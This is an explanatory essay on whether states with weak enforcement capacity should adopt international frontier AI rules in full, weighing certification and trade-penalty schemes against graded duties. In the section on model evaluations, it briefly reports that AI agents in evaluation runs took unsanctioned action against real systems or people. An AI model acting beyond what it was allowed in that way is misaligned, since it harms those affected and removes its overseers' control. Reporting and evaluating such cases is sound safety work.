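# Requiring states with weak enforcement capacity to adopt international frontier AI rules in full

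## What the rules would ask of a state, and which states could not deliver it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the development work and computing facilities behind them. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these models, but people use them in most of the world, so some governments have called for common international rules. As of December 2026, no binding treaty on frontier AI exists. A treaty would place duties on governments, and many lack both the staff and the legal powers to carry them out.

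The negotiators would then have to decide what to demand of such governments. They could demand full adoption, which would oblige a state to take on every common rule as written. Advocates of full adoption often pair it with external supervision, in which a body the state does not control monitors, inspects or corrects its enforcement. Whether it makes sense to require both from a state that cannot yet enforce the rules depends a good deal on what the rules would require it to do.

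### An example state

Suppose a foreign company owns and runs a 200-megawatt data centre in a country of about ten million people. The data centre holds roughly 100,000 advanced AI chips, which the company imported under another country's export licence. Customers abroad rent most of the machines. No frontier developer is based in the host country. The digital regulator employs thirty people, who license telecom operators and handle data protection complaints. None of them has tested a large AI model, and the law gives them no right to enter a data centre. The courts function but are slow. The data centre pays more tax than any other private site in its region, and the government would like a second one.

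The members of a new frontier AI regime are asking a fictional country, here called the host state, to join the regime, adopt all of its rules and admit outside supervisors.

### Seven tasks for its government

Proposals for frontier AI rules differ in detail, but a complete rulebook would give a government at least seven jobs.

1. Register large computing facilities. The regulator sets or copies a threshold, in chips, electricity or computing operations, and keeps a list of who owns each site above it and who rents it. The host state has one such building with one grid connection, so thirty officials could manage this.

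2. License developers. A licence gives a government a hold over a company because the government can withdraw it. The host state has no developer to license. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, describe this as the shared position of countries without a frontier company, which have to govern models built abroad by firms that they can neither license nor tax. The most the host state can do is license the data centre's operator and write conditions about tenants into that licence.

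3. Obtain model evaluations. These are tests of whether a model can, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The government needs either its own testers or a right to the developer's results, plus somebody able to judge them. The work is hazardous even for specialists. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

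4. Receive incident reports. Opening a mailbox costs little. Deciding what belongs in it is harder, and existing laws disagree: California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, attaches duties to "critical safety incidents", a category with no direct counterpart in the EU's AI Act. A report also has to reach an official who can act on it the same night.

5. Inspect sites. Inspectors need a legal right of entry, and then the skill to tell from logs, network traffic and power use whether a tenant is training a new frontier model or merely serving an old one to customers. The host state has neither.

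6. Control chip re-exports. Customs officers have to know which chips arrived, check that they are still in their racks, and stop a shipment to a buyer whom the original exporting country has barred.

7. Punish breaches. This takes penalties that a large foreign company would notice, courts that will uphold them, and ministers who are prepared to lose the data centre.

The host state would do some of these jobs tolerably well and others not at all. Registration is clerical work, but evaluation needs people whom AI companies also want to hire, and inspection cannot begin without a new statute. It would therefore be misleading to call a state simply able or unable to enforce the rules.

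### Inability and unwillingness

Enforcement capacity is a state's practical ability to detect breaches of a rule and act on them. It requires staff, skills, money, legal powers and working courts. A weak-capacity state lacks that ability for the rules in question, even if it is willing to enforce them. A country with a first-rate tax office may still be a weak-capacity state for frontier AI rules.

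Some states could enforce the rules but are unwilling to adopt them. The United States has the laboratories, testers and courts, but its government refuses international rules. The host state might have the opposite problem, with a government that wants the rules but cannot apply them. Money and training help in that case, but they do not make an unwilling government adopt the rules.

In practice, inability and unwillingness to enforce the rules are hard to tell apart. The host government earns tax from the data centre, and a minister who would rather not know what the tenants are doing can blame an understaffed regulator. But if donors pay for ten inspectors, parliament grants a right of entry, and nobody has inspected anything a year later, outsiders can reasonably doubt that lack of capacity is the main reason. The same case shows why lawyers separate formal compliance, which is having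 the required law, from practical compliance, which is applying it. The host state could reach formal compliance in a few months by copying the text.

More staff would not solve every enforcement problem. Thirty more officials would not give the host state leverage over a developer in California. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues summarise, goes further, arguing that countries without frontier developers cannot realistically constrain frontier development through their own laws and should concentrate on how people deploy the models. He points to the EU's AI Act, whose implementation has been delayed repeatedly. His argument has some force for licensing and pre-release evaluation, but less for registration, inspection and chip control, because those rules apply to a building on the host state's own territory.

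A 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues coded the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, provision by provision, and recorded gaps as well as rules. Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of the four areas examined: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Yet only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Four in five of the responsible bodies have mandates that predate general-purpose AI, and almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on its findings.

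It would be premature to treat these figures as a measure of weak capacity. A parliament may leave evaluation voluntary because it wants investment or because the country has too few testers, and a count of provisions cannot distinguish between these reasons. A strict law does not prove that a state has strong capacity either. According to the same survey, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample. These drafts reflect the countries' ambitions but do not show how many inspectors they employ.

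Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assess capacity more directly. For the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led body, they and a large group of contributors assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness, with a cut-off at the end of August 2026. Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation, but worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The group worked from public documents, so a country that documents its work well online may look readier than it is, and the group warns against drawing conclusions about countries outside the sample. Still, both surveys show that strategies and responsible ministries are common, while bodies with the skill and the power to check a model are rare. This shortage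 extends well beyond poor countries, so a regime that insisted on full adoption would face gaps among its richer members too.

### What "require" can mean in treaty law

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies how treaties work, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without its consent. Article 35 adds that a state outside the treaty takes on an obligation only by accepting it expressly and in writing. The members of a frontier AI regime therefore cannot legally impose the rules on the host state against its will. They can only "require" adoption through conditionality, which means making a benefit, such as membership or market access, depend on adopting or applying the rules.

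The EU is the most developed example. Accession means joining an existing treaty or organisation on terms largely set by its existing members, and a country that accedes to the EU must adopt the acquis, the whole body of EU law. Association is a looser treaty link, under which a non-member adopts some of an organisation's rules in return for some of its benefits. Both require consent, though a small country that depends on a large neighbour's market may have little real freedom to refuse. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives such a country little protection. Article 52 voids treaties concluded under the unlawful threat or use of force, but the convention has no equivalent article on economic pressure, which the negotiating conference condemned only in a separate declaration.

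A state can also limit its consent to a treaty through a reservation, which is its own declaration, when it signs or ratifies, that certain provisions will not apply to it or will apply differently. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows reservations within limits, but a treaty may forbid them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for all its articles. A frontier AI treaty that required full adoption would have to forbid them too, because otherwise each state could choose which rules to accept. It could still contain derogations, which are temporary or permanent exceptions to a common rule that the parties agree among themselves. A derogation with an end date, after which the rule applies in full, is called a transition period.

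If the host state ratified the complete rulebook without a transition period, it would probably be in breach from the day the treaty took effect. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a party from using its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, so the missing right of entry would be no defence. Article 61 recognises impossibility of performance, but only where an object indispensable for carrying out the treaty has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. A shortage of inspectors would not qualify. This risk explains the interest in jurisdictional certification, a finding by an international body that a state's laws and enforcement meet the common standard.

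The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. This treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, permits almost no reservations but, by contrast, gives its parties a wide choice of means. For example, each party must address the risks that private companies create, but declares for itself whether it will apply the convention's principles to those companies or take "other appropriate measures". Full adoption therefore depends as much on the content of the duties as on a ban on reservations.

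Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, traces this looseness to a bargain that gave up stricter obligations for wider membership. The European Commission and many EU governments preferred a flexible text that many states might join to an ambitious one that few would. They could accept this because the AI Act would bind EU members anyway. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, also wanted flexibility, especially on the private sector. Hoxtell expects the exemptions for most private activity and for national security to limit the treaty's effect.

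The host state could join such a convention with modest measures and an honest report, and its partners would learn almost nothing about what runs in the data centre. States in its position also had little part in writing the text. Schwab and colleagues count eleven states from outside the Council of Europe in the negotiations, none of them African. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Hoxtell judges that its value will depend on whether states beyond Europe ratify it.

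### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

At the UN General Assembly's opening debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) sorts that week's outcomes into three groups: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow arrangement between the United States and China, and new UN processes open to all members.

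The main coalition formed around *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a short statement that the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched on 21 September. It has three parts. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

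The statement's first signatories were 22 leaders, from twenty countries and the European Commission. The countries include Kenya, Moldova, Kazakhstan and South Africa as well as Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, so interest in frontier AI rules is evidently not confined to rich countries. But the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It does not mention full adoption, and its promise of access to expertise for every region leaves open who would pay. It is therefore weak evidence that Kenya or Moldova would accept outside inspectors.

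The absentees matter at least as much. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not join at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Their reasons differ. Two days later, the British foreign secretary told the Security Council that Britain was working towards a single set of global principles and standards (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

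At the same meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. "Superintelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general. But The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* also quotes Kratsios as wanting the UN to share best practices "to build domestic capacity". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that in June a State Department official saw possible benefits in coordinating with partners on some security threats. Washington might therefore tolerate help for the host state's regulator while opposing the rules that the regulator would enforce.

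China publicly supports international cooperation and opposes what its ambassador called an "us-versus-them clique" in technology, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. It is also building its own organisation. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in China. These statements support cooperation in general but do not include consent to foreign supervision of Chinese developers.

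In September the United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) objects that they left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, and that the agreement does nothing for verification or for other countries. The objection seems fair in the case of the host state. Washington and Beijing might well discuss an accident in its data centre, and the agreement gives its government no part in that discussion.

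Governments at the UN disagree partly about what the problem is. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, observes that they perceive the risks of AI very differently, especially across the divide between developed and developing countries. In November a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on non-military AI by 79 votes to 57. Russia's draft calls for wider access to the technology for developing nations and opposes a few countries and companies monopolising it, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The United States and the EU objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

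Conditionality requires a benefit that can be withheld from states that do not adopt the common rules, but so far neither the Call nor the US-China channel offers third countries one. The host state mainly wants chips, models and foreign investment. American companies can supply much of that, and the US government has said it wants no global regulator.

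## The case for full adoption with outside certification

Advocates of full adoption think the members of a frontier AI regime should not leave the host state out, even though doing so could save them trouble. A country that stays outside the rules, or signs them and does not enforce them, may deprive all the others of the protection they joined for.

### What one lax state can undo

People running a dangerous AI project need only one country that fails to stop them. If the harm can cross borders, each country's protection depends on the government that is worst at stopping such projects, and stricter enforcement elsewhere does little to help. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of how harm can cross borders: a thief can copy a model and send it abroad over the internet, and terrorists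 could release a biological agent far from the country where someone used AI to design it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, takes the argument furthest. It wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty starts from the premise that if "anyone, anywhere" builds such a system with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome, which would make a single failure enough. But the weakest-link argument does not depend on this premise, because it applies to any serious harm that spreads.

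The chance of at least one breach rises with the number of states. Suppose that 150 states each have an independent 99 percent chance of preventing a breach in a given year. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 percent, which leaves a 78 percent chance of at least one breach. With ten states, the chance of a breach is only about 10 percent. To match that with 150 states, each would have to fail one-fifteenth as often.

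If success rates differ, there is a case for pressing the weakest states in particular. Suppose 140 states each have a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a breach and ten have only a 90 percent chance. The chance of at least one breach is then about 70 percent. Making the 140 good enforcers perfect would reduce it only to 65 percent, whereas raising the ten poor ones to 99 percent would reduce it to 21 percent.

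These figures assume that breaches are independent, which is hardly realistic. If all 150 regulators relied on the same test, a developer who found a way round it could get past them all. If failures always coincided, the chance of at least one breach would fall from 78 percent to 1 percent, but the breach would occur everywhere at once. A company that 149 governments have turned away will also try the 150th, so the success rate of the laxest state with enough computing power matters most. Most of the 150 states have no large data centre and therefore little to prevent, so the relevant number may at present be nearer to ten. The 99 percent success rate is also an assumption, and the calculation is meant to show how fast small failure rates add up, not to forecast breaches.

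The number of states that could host frontier AI projects is likely to grow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. A December 2025 post by MIRI suggests that the computation needed to match existing models might fall by as much as sixtyfold a year. Countries that have nothing to regulate now could therefore become possible hosts within a few years, which is probably the best reason to bind them early. But the same trend makes enforcement harder for them. Scher and colleagues think that authorities can easily find a site with 100,000 chips, but that finding clusters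 of fewer than 100 may become quite difficult.

### Certifying governments and not companies

Trager and his eleven co-authors, two of them from Microsoft, offer the most developed plan for making states adopt and enforce common rules. The plan covers only civilian AI because they expect arms control to take longer.

States would first agree on minimum standards for risks they all share, chiefly threats to public safety, and would leave matters such as privacy to national law. Full adoption would therefore mean accepting all of a fairly short rulebook, though each government could choose its own legal means. As one possible standard, Trager and colleagues sketch licences for training and releasing large models, for the companies that train them, and for data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 specialised chips. The host state's data centre is a hundred times that size, so its operator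 would have to turn away unlicensed developers, account for every chip, guard models against theft and report any customer who was training a frontier model.

A new International AI Organization would then certify jurisdictions. To be certified, a state would have to put the standards into law and have the capacity to enforce them reliably. Trager and colleagues compare this with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, which reviews countries' laws and also assesses countries against eleven practical outcomes.

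The organisation would deal with national regulators, who would deal with the companies. It would not certify companies itself, mainly because international inspectors inside a leading developer might learn its algorithms and training methods, and could leak them to a rival state. Small states could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf, but their own governments would still have to impose the penalties.

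Certification would matter because uncertified states would face trade restrictions. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to them. Both measures would hurt a state that hosts data centres. Foreign customers who trained models there could not sell the resulting products in participating states, so they would rent machines elsewhere. Data centre operators could not replace their chips as they aged. The export ban would need US participation, because US companies design most of the chips.

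The import ban is the weaker of the two measures. Customs officers can stop chips at the border, but software doesn't pass through customs, and a finished product may not show where its model was trained. Trager and colleagues accept that controls would have to develop further to deal with software.

The legal position looks easier. Each participating state would act through its own trade law, and Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, counts the scheme's not needing a treaty as an advantage. World trade agreements allow restrictions for safety and security, provided safety measures do not discriminate arbitrarily. On a first reading, Trager and colleagues find the bans they propose compatible with those agreements. A government that had tried to meet the standard and lacked only the staff might still contest a blanket ban on its products.

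A further, optional step in the plan addresses the usual weakness of sanctions. A government that stops trading with a rule-breaker bears the cost itself, while the others share the benefit, so each would rather leave it to others. Trager and colleagues propose making the import and export bans part of the standard, so that a state can be certified only if its own law already contains them. Harack calls this "strong" enforcement, as opposed to "basic" enforcement, in which each government decides for itself.

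Under basic enforcement, a certified country could keep buying AI services from an uncertified neighbour, but under strong enforcement it would risk losing its own certificate, and with it its AI trade with every other member. The neighbour would therefore be punished by default, and governments that wanted to spare it would first have to persuade the other members to change the common standard.

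Strong enforcement also has drawbacks. Trager and colleagues expect that founding states would need more political will to launch it, and they warn that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade. Once a large market has left, a certificate is worth less to everyone else, and some of them may leave too. The requirement that makes rich members punish reliably also makes certification harder for states with weak enforcement capacity. They would have to police their own imports for AI from uncertified countries, which is at least as demanding as any of the seven tasks they already struggle with.

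Evidence that trade measures work is encouraging but indirect. Trager and colleagues draw on the audits and blacklists used in aviation and finance. They also draw on *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, a 2022 article in which Hoffman and colleagues found that trade-linked agreements were the exception and were much more likely to succeed. But states may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to keep. If so, adding such penalties to an AI treaty would achieve less than the comparison suggests.

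Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could set up the organisation and draw in other states through their trade policies. On this view, each newcomer would have to adopt the rules in full to join, and near-universal membership would come last.

### Two later versions

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the FATF's risk group and led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, has proposed a regime closer to the financial model. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that finance is a better guide than nuclear arms control because private firms build AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread across the world. Governments would agree on broad norms and translate them into criteria for real-world results, since technical procedures would be obsolete within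 months. Independent panels of public and private members would assess both companies and states. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, and the others would face rising costs. Wagman considers a US-China understanding essential but insufficient, and looks to a wider coalition such as the G20 to apply pressure.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, September 2026) adds a trigger. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI systems do by themselves, and specified development steps would slow or stop when those signs appeared. The aim is to make cheating detectable, and its consequences serious enough that governments are better off complying even if they don't trust each other.

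Criteria based on results suit a field that changes this fast, but they do not make a weak regulator's job easier. Officials can follow a checklist without understanding much about models, but they need to understand a good deal to show that no dangerous training is taking place in a rented data centre. Wagman's May article offers no plan for governments that accept the criteria but cannot meet them.

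The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. It would stop frontier development, whereas Trager and colleagues would license it. Scher and colleagues republished the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026. They concede that the political will for it does not exist, and offer it as an end point that governments could build towards in stages.

The treaty's fifteen articles would require a great deal of national governments. Each party would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about the level at which Trager and colleagues would begin to require a licence. Within 120 days, it would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move them all into declared facilities. It would have to update its register of chips at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. It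 would also need an agency with the power to penalise banned research, and would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a request from the treaty's Executive Council.

The host state could declare its one large data centre on the first day. Smaller clusters would be harder to identify because they might be in universities, banks or the back rooms of trading companies. Finding them takes sales records, interviews and police work, and thirty telecom officials could hardly do that in four months. The draft does reduce the state's work at declared sites, where international staff and other parties would do much of the monitoring.

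States outside the treaty would fare worse. By default, parties would not sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines. Article XII also permits "protective actions" against any state, party or not, that is credibly moving towards superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on hardware as a last resort. Because outsiders will not have consented, the draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many international lawyers would reject such a broad reading of that right. A party could leave on twelve months' notice, but would have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters when it left.

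Members other than the great powers would have little control over the rules they adopted, because amendments take effect when the members of the Executive Council agree, and the council initially consists of the United States and China. The host state would accept the present rulebook and, in effect, any later one. In return, the council's members would pay the coalition's regular budget.

None of the treaty's articles obliges richer parties to train or finance a weak regulator. An appendix says only that countries looking for chips may "optionally enlist external assistance". In *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?*, a blog post from November 2025, MIRI expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies, and it recommends technical assistance and cost-sharing for poorer members. The recommendation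 is sensible, but it is not in the treaty that governments would be asked to sign.

### When a state would join, and when it would enforce

All three proposals rely on rewards and penalties to change what governments do. The political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier developed the "external incentives model" of how this works from the EU's eastern enlargement, which took in ten formerly communist countries. Their 2004 paper, *Governance by Conditionality*, found that the model best explained why candidate countries adopted EU rules. In the model, a government accepts the conditions if it expects to gain more from the reward than it loses by meeting them.

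They state the model in words, but its core fits on one line. Let B be the yearly value of membership, A the cost of adopting the rules and E the cost of enforcing them. Let q be the chance that a state receives the benefit if it meets the conditions, and r the chance that it receives the benefit anyway. The state will join and comply if

(q − r) × B > A + E.

Suppose, for illustration, that membership is worth $50 million a year to the host state in chips and investment, while adoption costs $3 million and enforcement $12 million. If q is 90 percent and r is 30 percent, the expected gain is $30 million against a cost of $15 million, so the government joins. If the members often relent, so that r rises to 70 percent, the gain falls to $10 million and the government does better by waiting.

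The second case shows why credibility matters in the model. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, require both a believable promise to give the reward and a believable threat to withhold it. Rewards also work better when they are large and soon, and when governments know exactly what they have to do. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier again call credibility crucial in the 2019 journal version of that paper. An independent certifying body could help by spelling out the conditions, giving regular feedback and making it harder for members to approve a friendly state that hasn't met the conditions.

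After a state has joined, the calculation changes, because it already has the reward and has already paid for adoption. Let P be the penalty for not enforcing and d the chance that others detect the failure and impose the penalty. The state will enforce if

d × P > E.

If the host state has only a 20 percent chance of losing the full $50 million, the expected penalty is $10 million, and the government saves money by neglecting its $12 million duty. At a 30 percent chance, the expected penalty is $15 million, and enforcement costs less than neglect. Regular audits raise d, and a certificate that the organisation can withdraw keeps P high. The EU cannot threaten to refuse membership to a country that has already joined, so Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier expected compliance to slip after accession. Compliance with single-market law mostly did not slip, so the second inequality evidently does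 not fully explain why states enforce.

Both inequalities assume that the government has a choice. Suppose that the host state can raise only $4 million of the $12 million, or that it has the money but cannot find anyone qualified to examine a model. A larger B would make its government keener to join but no more able to enforce the rules. A larger P would not help either, because the state will fail the audit whatever its ministers decide, so the penalty gives them no reason to behave differently. If joining and failing is penalized more heavily than staying out, a willing but weak government will stay out, and the regime will lose a state that it needs under the weakest-link argument.

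Advocates can reply that states can build capacity. A government that expects $50 million a year might borrow the missing $8 million, hire abroad and train its own inspectors. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier treat lack of capacity as one of the costs of adoption, and report that it was not a major issue for the eastern candidates before they joined. But they caution that other groups of countries may differ, and the eastern candidates had years to prepare.

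A certification regime cannot easily give states more time. A later deadline would let the host state pass a law and build an inspectorate, but in the model, delaying the reward also makes a government less willing to accept the burden of adoption. The 120-day period in the draft by Scher and colleagues avoids that problem, but the host state's parliament would probably not have settled the inspectors' right of entry by then.

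## The case for duties that grow with capacity

A state that cannot hire anyone able to examine a model will fail an audit, however large the penalty for failing. Supporters of graded duties conclude that a state should owe only what it can perform. It would join with a short list of obligations and take on more as its capacity grows.

The case for duties that grow with capacity rests on three claims. First, much non-compliance comes from inability, unclear rules and delay rather than bad faith. Second, punishing a government for failing to do what it cannot do changes nothing. Third, a rule that nobody can keep weakens respect for related rules.

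### Why states break rules they have accepted

In *On Compliance*, the standard account of innocent non-compliance, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that governments seldom set out to violate a treaty. Often the text is ambiguous, so a state can sincerely read it differently from its partners. Social and economic changes also take years, so a state assessed early will look worse than it is. Other governments lack the means to do what they promised. Chayes and Chayes treat all three as "defenses" in the legal sense, facts that excuse what looks like a breach.

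"On Compliance" (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) distinguishes duties that govern a state's own conduct from duties that require it to control private conduct. Any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Cutting sulphur dioxide by 30 percent is much harder, because the government must change how power stations and drivers behave, which takes statutes, detailed regulations, technical judgement and money. Rich states also fail to control private conduct. Iraq's secret nuclear programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and ability to control such exports were presumably at their highest.

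Frontier AI rules mostly concern private conduct, so the host state has a fair claim to extra time for inspection. Its claim is weaker where the duty is to withhold something, such as a building permit, a grid connection or a tax break for an unregistered data centre. Refusing these takes a few of the thirty officials the host state already has.

It is hard to say how much non-compliance comes from inability. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure general compliance with treaties, and their working assumption is that states are ready to comply. Some of their better evidence comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half the members had fully reported their yearly consumption of these chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries, and an expert group found that they lacked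 the knowledge and technical skill to collect the figures. But a government has little reason to hide such statistics, whereas the host government earns tax from the tenants it would inspect.

The claim about punishment is easier to accept, since a larger fine does not give a state more inspectors. Chayes and Chayes add that sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They would rather clarify the rule, offer help and make the government explain itself in public until it has no excuses left. A state that still does not comply is openly defying the treaty. The Soviet Union ended up in that position over a radar at Krasnoyarsk, which breached a 1972 treaty on missile defences. It first called the radar a space-tracking station, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the installation. Persuasion took years, even though the United States had also linked the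 dispute to future arms control agreements.

The claim that rules a state cannot keep weaken its other rules has the least support, and *On Compliance* partly contradicts it. American drivers routinely exceed the speed limit by about ten miles an hour without the limit collapsing, and Chayes and Chayes think most treaties can survive similar noncompliance. They suspect there is a tipping point at which widespread defection, or one flagrant breach by a major power, brings down the regime, but the host state is not a major power. For a small regulator, the more likely harm is wasted staff time. If the law gives thirty officials all seven tasks at once, some of them will have to leave the register, which they could keep properly, to attempt evaluations they cannot do.

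### Good records and easy treaties

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that states generally keep their treaties and that punishment has played little part in this, but they doubt that it tells us much. They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has cut none. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She does not consider that the orchestras with less practice may have chosen easier music.

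Governments tend not to sign treaties that they expect many members to break. Suppose twenty states agree to list data centres that they already list for tax purposes. Nineteen comply without any threat of penalties, so the compliance rate is 95 percent. The same states also consider a treaty that would require each of them to turn away tenants worth $20 million a year. Only six would comply without the threat of penalties, and nobody signs because everyone can foresee this. A researcher who surveys the treaties in force will find 95 percent compliance and no sanctions, and may wrongly conclude that the harder treaty would not need sanctions either.

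Downs and colleagues call the missing variable depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They model two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by cheating, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the cuts get deeper. A threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs and a 5 percent interest rate, but the history of trade also fits the pattern that deeper commitments need heavier penalties. When governments created the World Trade Organization to support deeper commitments, they also removed the losing party's power to veto a ruling.

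Both sides of this debate cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers as a success. From 1954 governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge, but hardly anyone could check a ship in mid-ocean, and discharges ran from three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks on new tankers, and compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes stress that port officials could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, while Downs and colleagues stress that officials could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day. Compliance probably depended on both easy inspection and the threat of detention. An AI regime might similarly require equipment, such as chips that report their own location, because a weak regulator could check this more easily than a data centre tenant's logs. Even then, someone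 would have to be willing to shut down a data centre that lacked the required equipment.

The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Downs and colleagues grant that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement together. They also allow that some deep arms reductions may have succeeded without much enforcement. Chayes and Chayes accept coercion in flagrant cases, and expect stricter compliance with security treaties because the stakes are higher. If the weakest-link argument is even roughly right, much of a frontier AI rulebook would call for the same strictness.

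Neither camp gives a reason to fine a regulator for having no testers. But the selection argument does expose a weakness in graded duties, which is that the host state could comply perfectly with a schedule that required almost nothing. A regime with graded duties would therefore need to publish how well each member complied with both the full rulebook and its own schedule.

### How the EU combines help and penalties

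Tallberg (2002) argues in *Paths to Compliance* that the two approaches work best together, and describes the EU's version as a "management-enforcement ladder". The bottom rung is money, guidance, exchanges of officials and extra time for new members. The next is monitoring, which relies heavily on complaints from citizens and companies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can then open a legal case, and since 1993 the EU's Court of Justice has been able to fine a state that ignores its judgment.

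Most disputes end before they reach court. Between 1978 and 2000, the European Commission sent twelve member states 15,577 formal notices of suspected violations. It issued a detailed legal opinion in 38 percent of these cases and took 11 percent to the European Court of Justice. From 1997 to 2000 it proposed fines in 21 cases, at between 6,000 and 264,000 euros a day, and the Court had to impose a fine in only one, over Greek waste-dumping in Crete. These figures slightly overstate how well the system works. Most proceedings concerned laws that governments had passed late or badly, because the Commission finds it much harder to see whether officials apply a law in practice.

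Tallberg attributes the violations to both unwillingness and inability to comply. Spain resisted EU air pollution rules that Germany found easy to follow because the EU had modelled them on German practice. Finland fell behind because its self-governing Åland Islands had their own legislative powers. Once Finland found a way to deal with this, proceedings against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999. Staff shortages also mattered, but they only partly matched the ranking of good and bad compliers, so Tallberg treats them as a supplementary cause.

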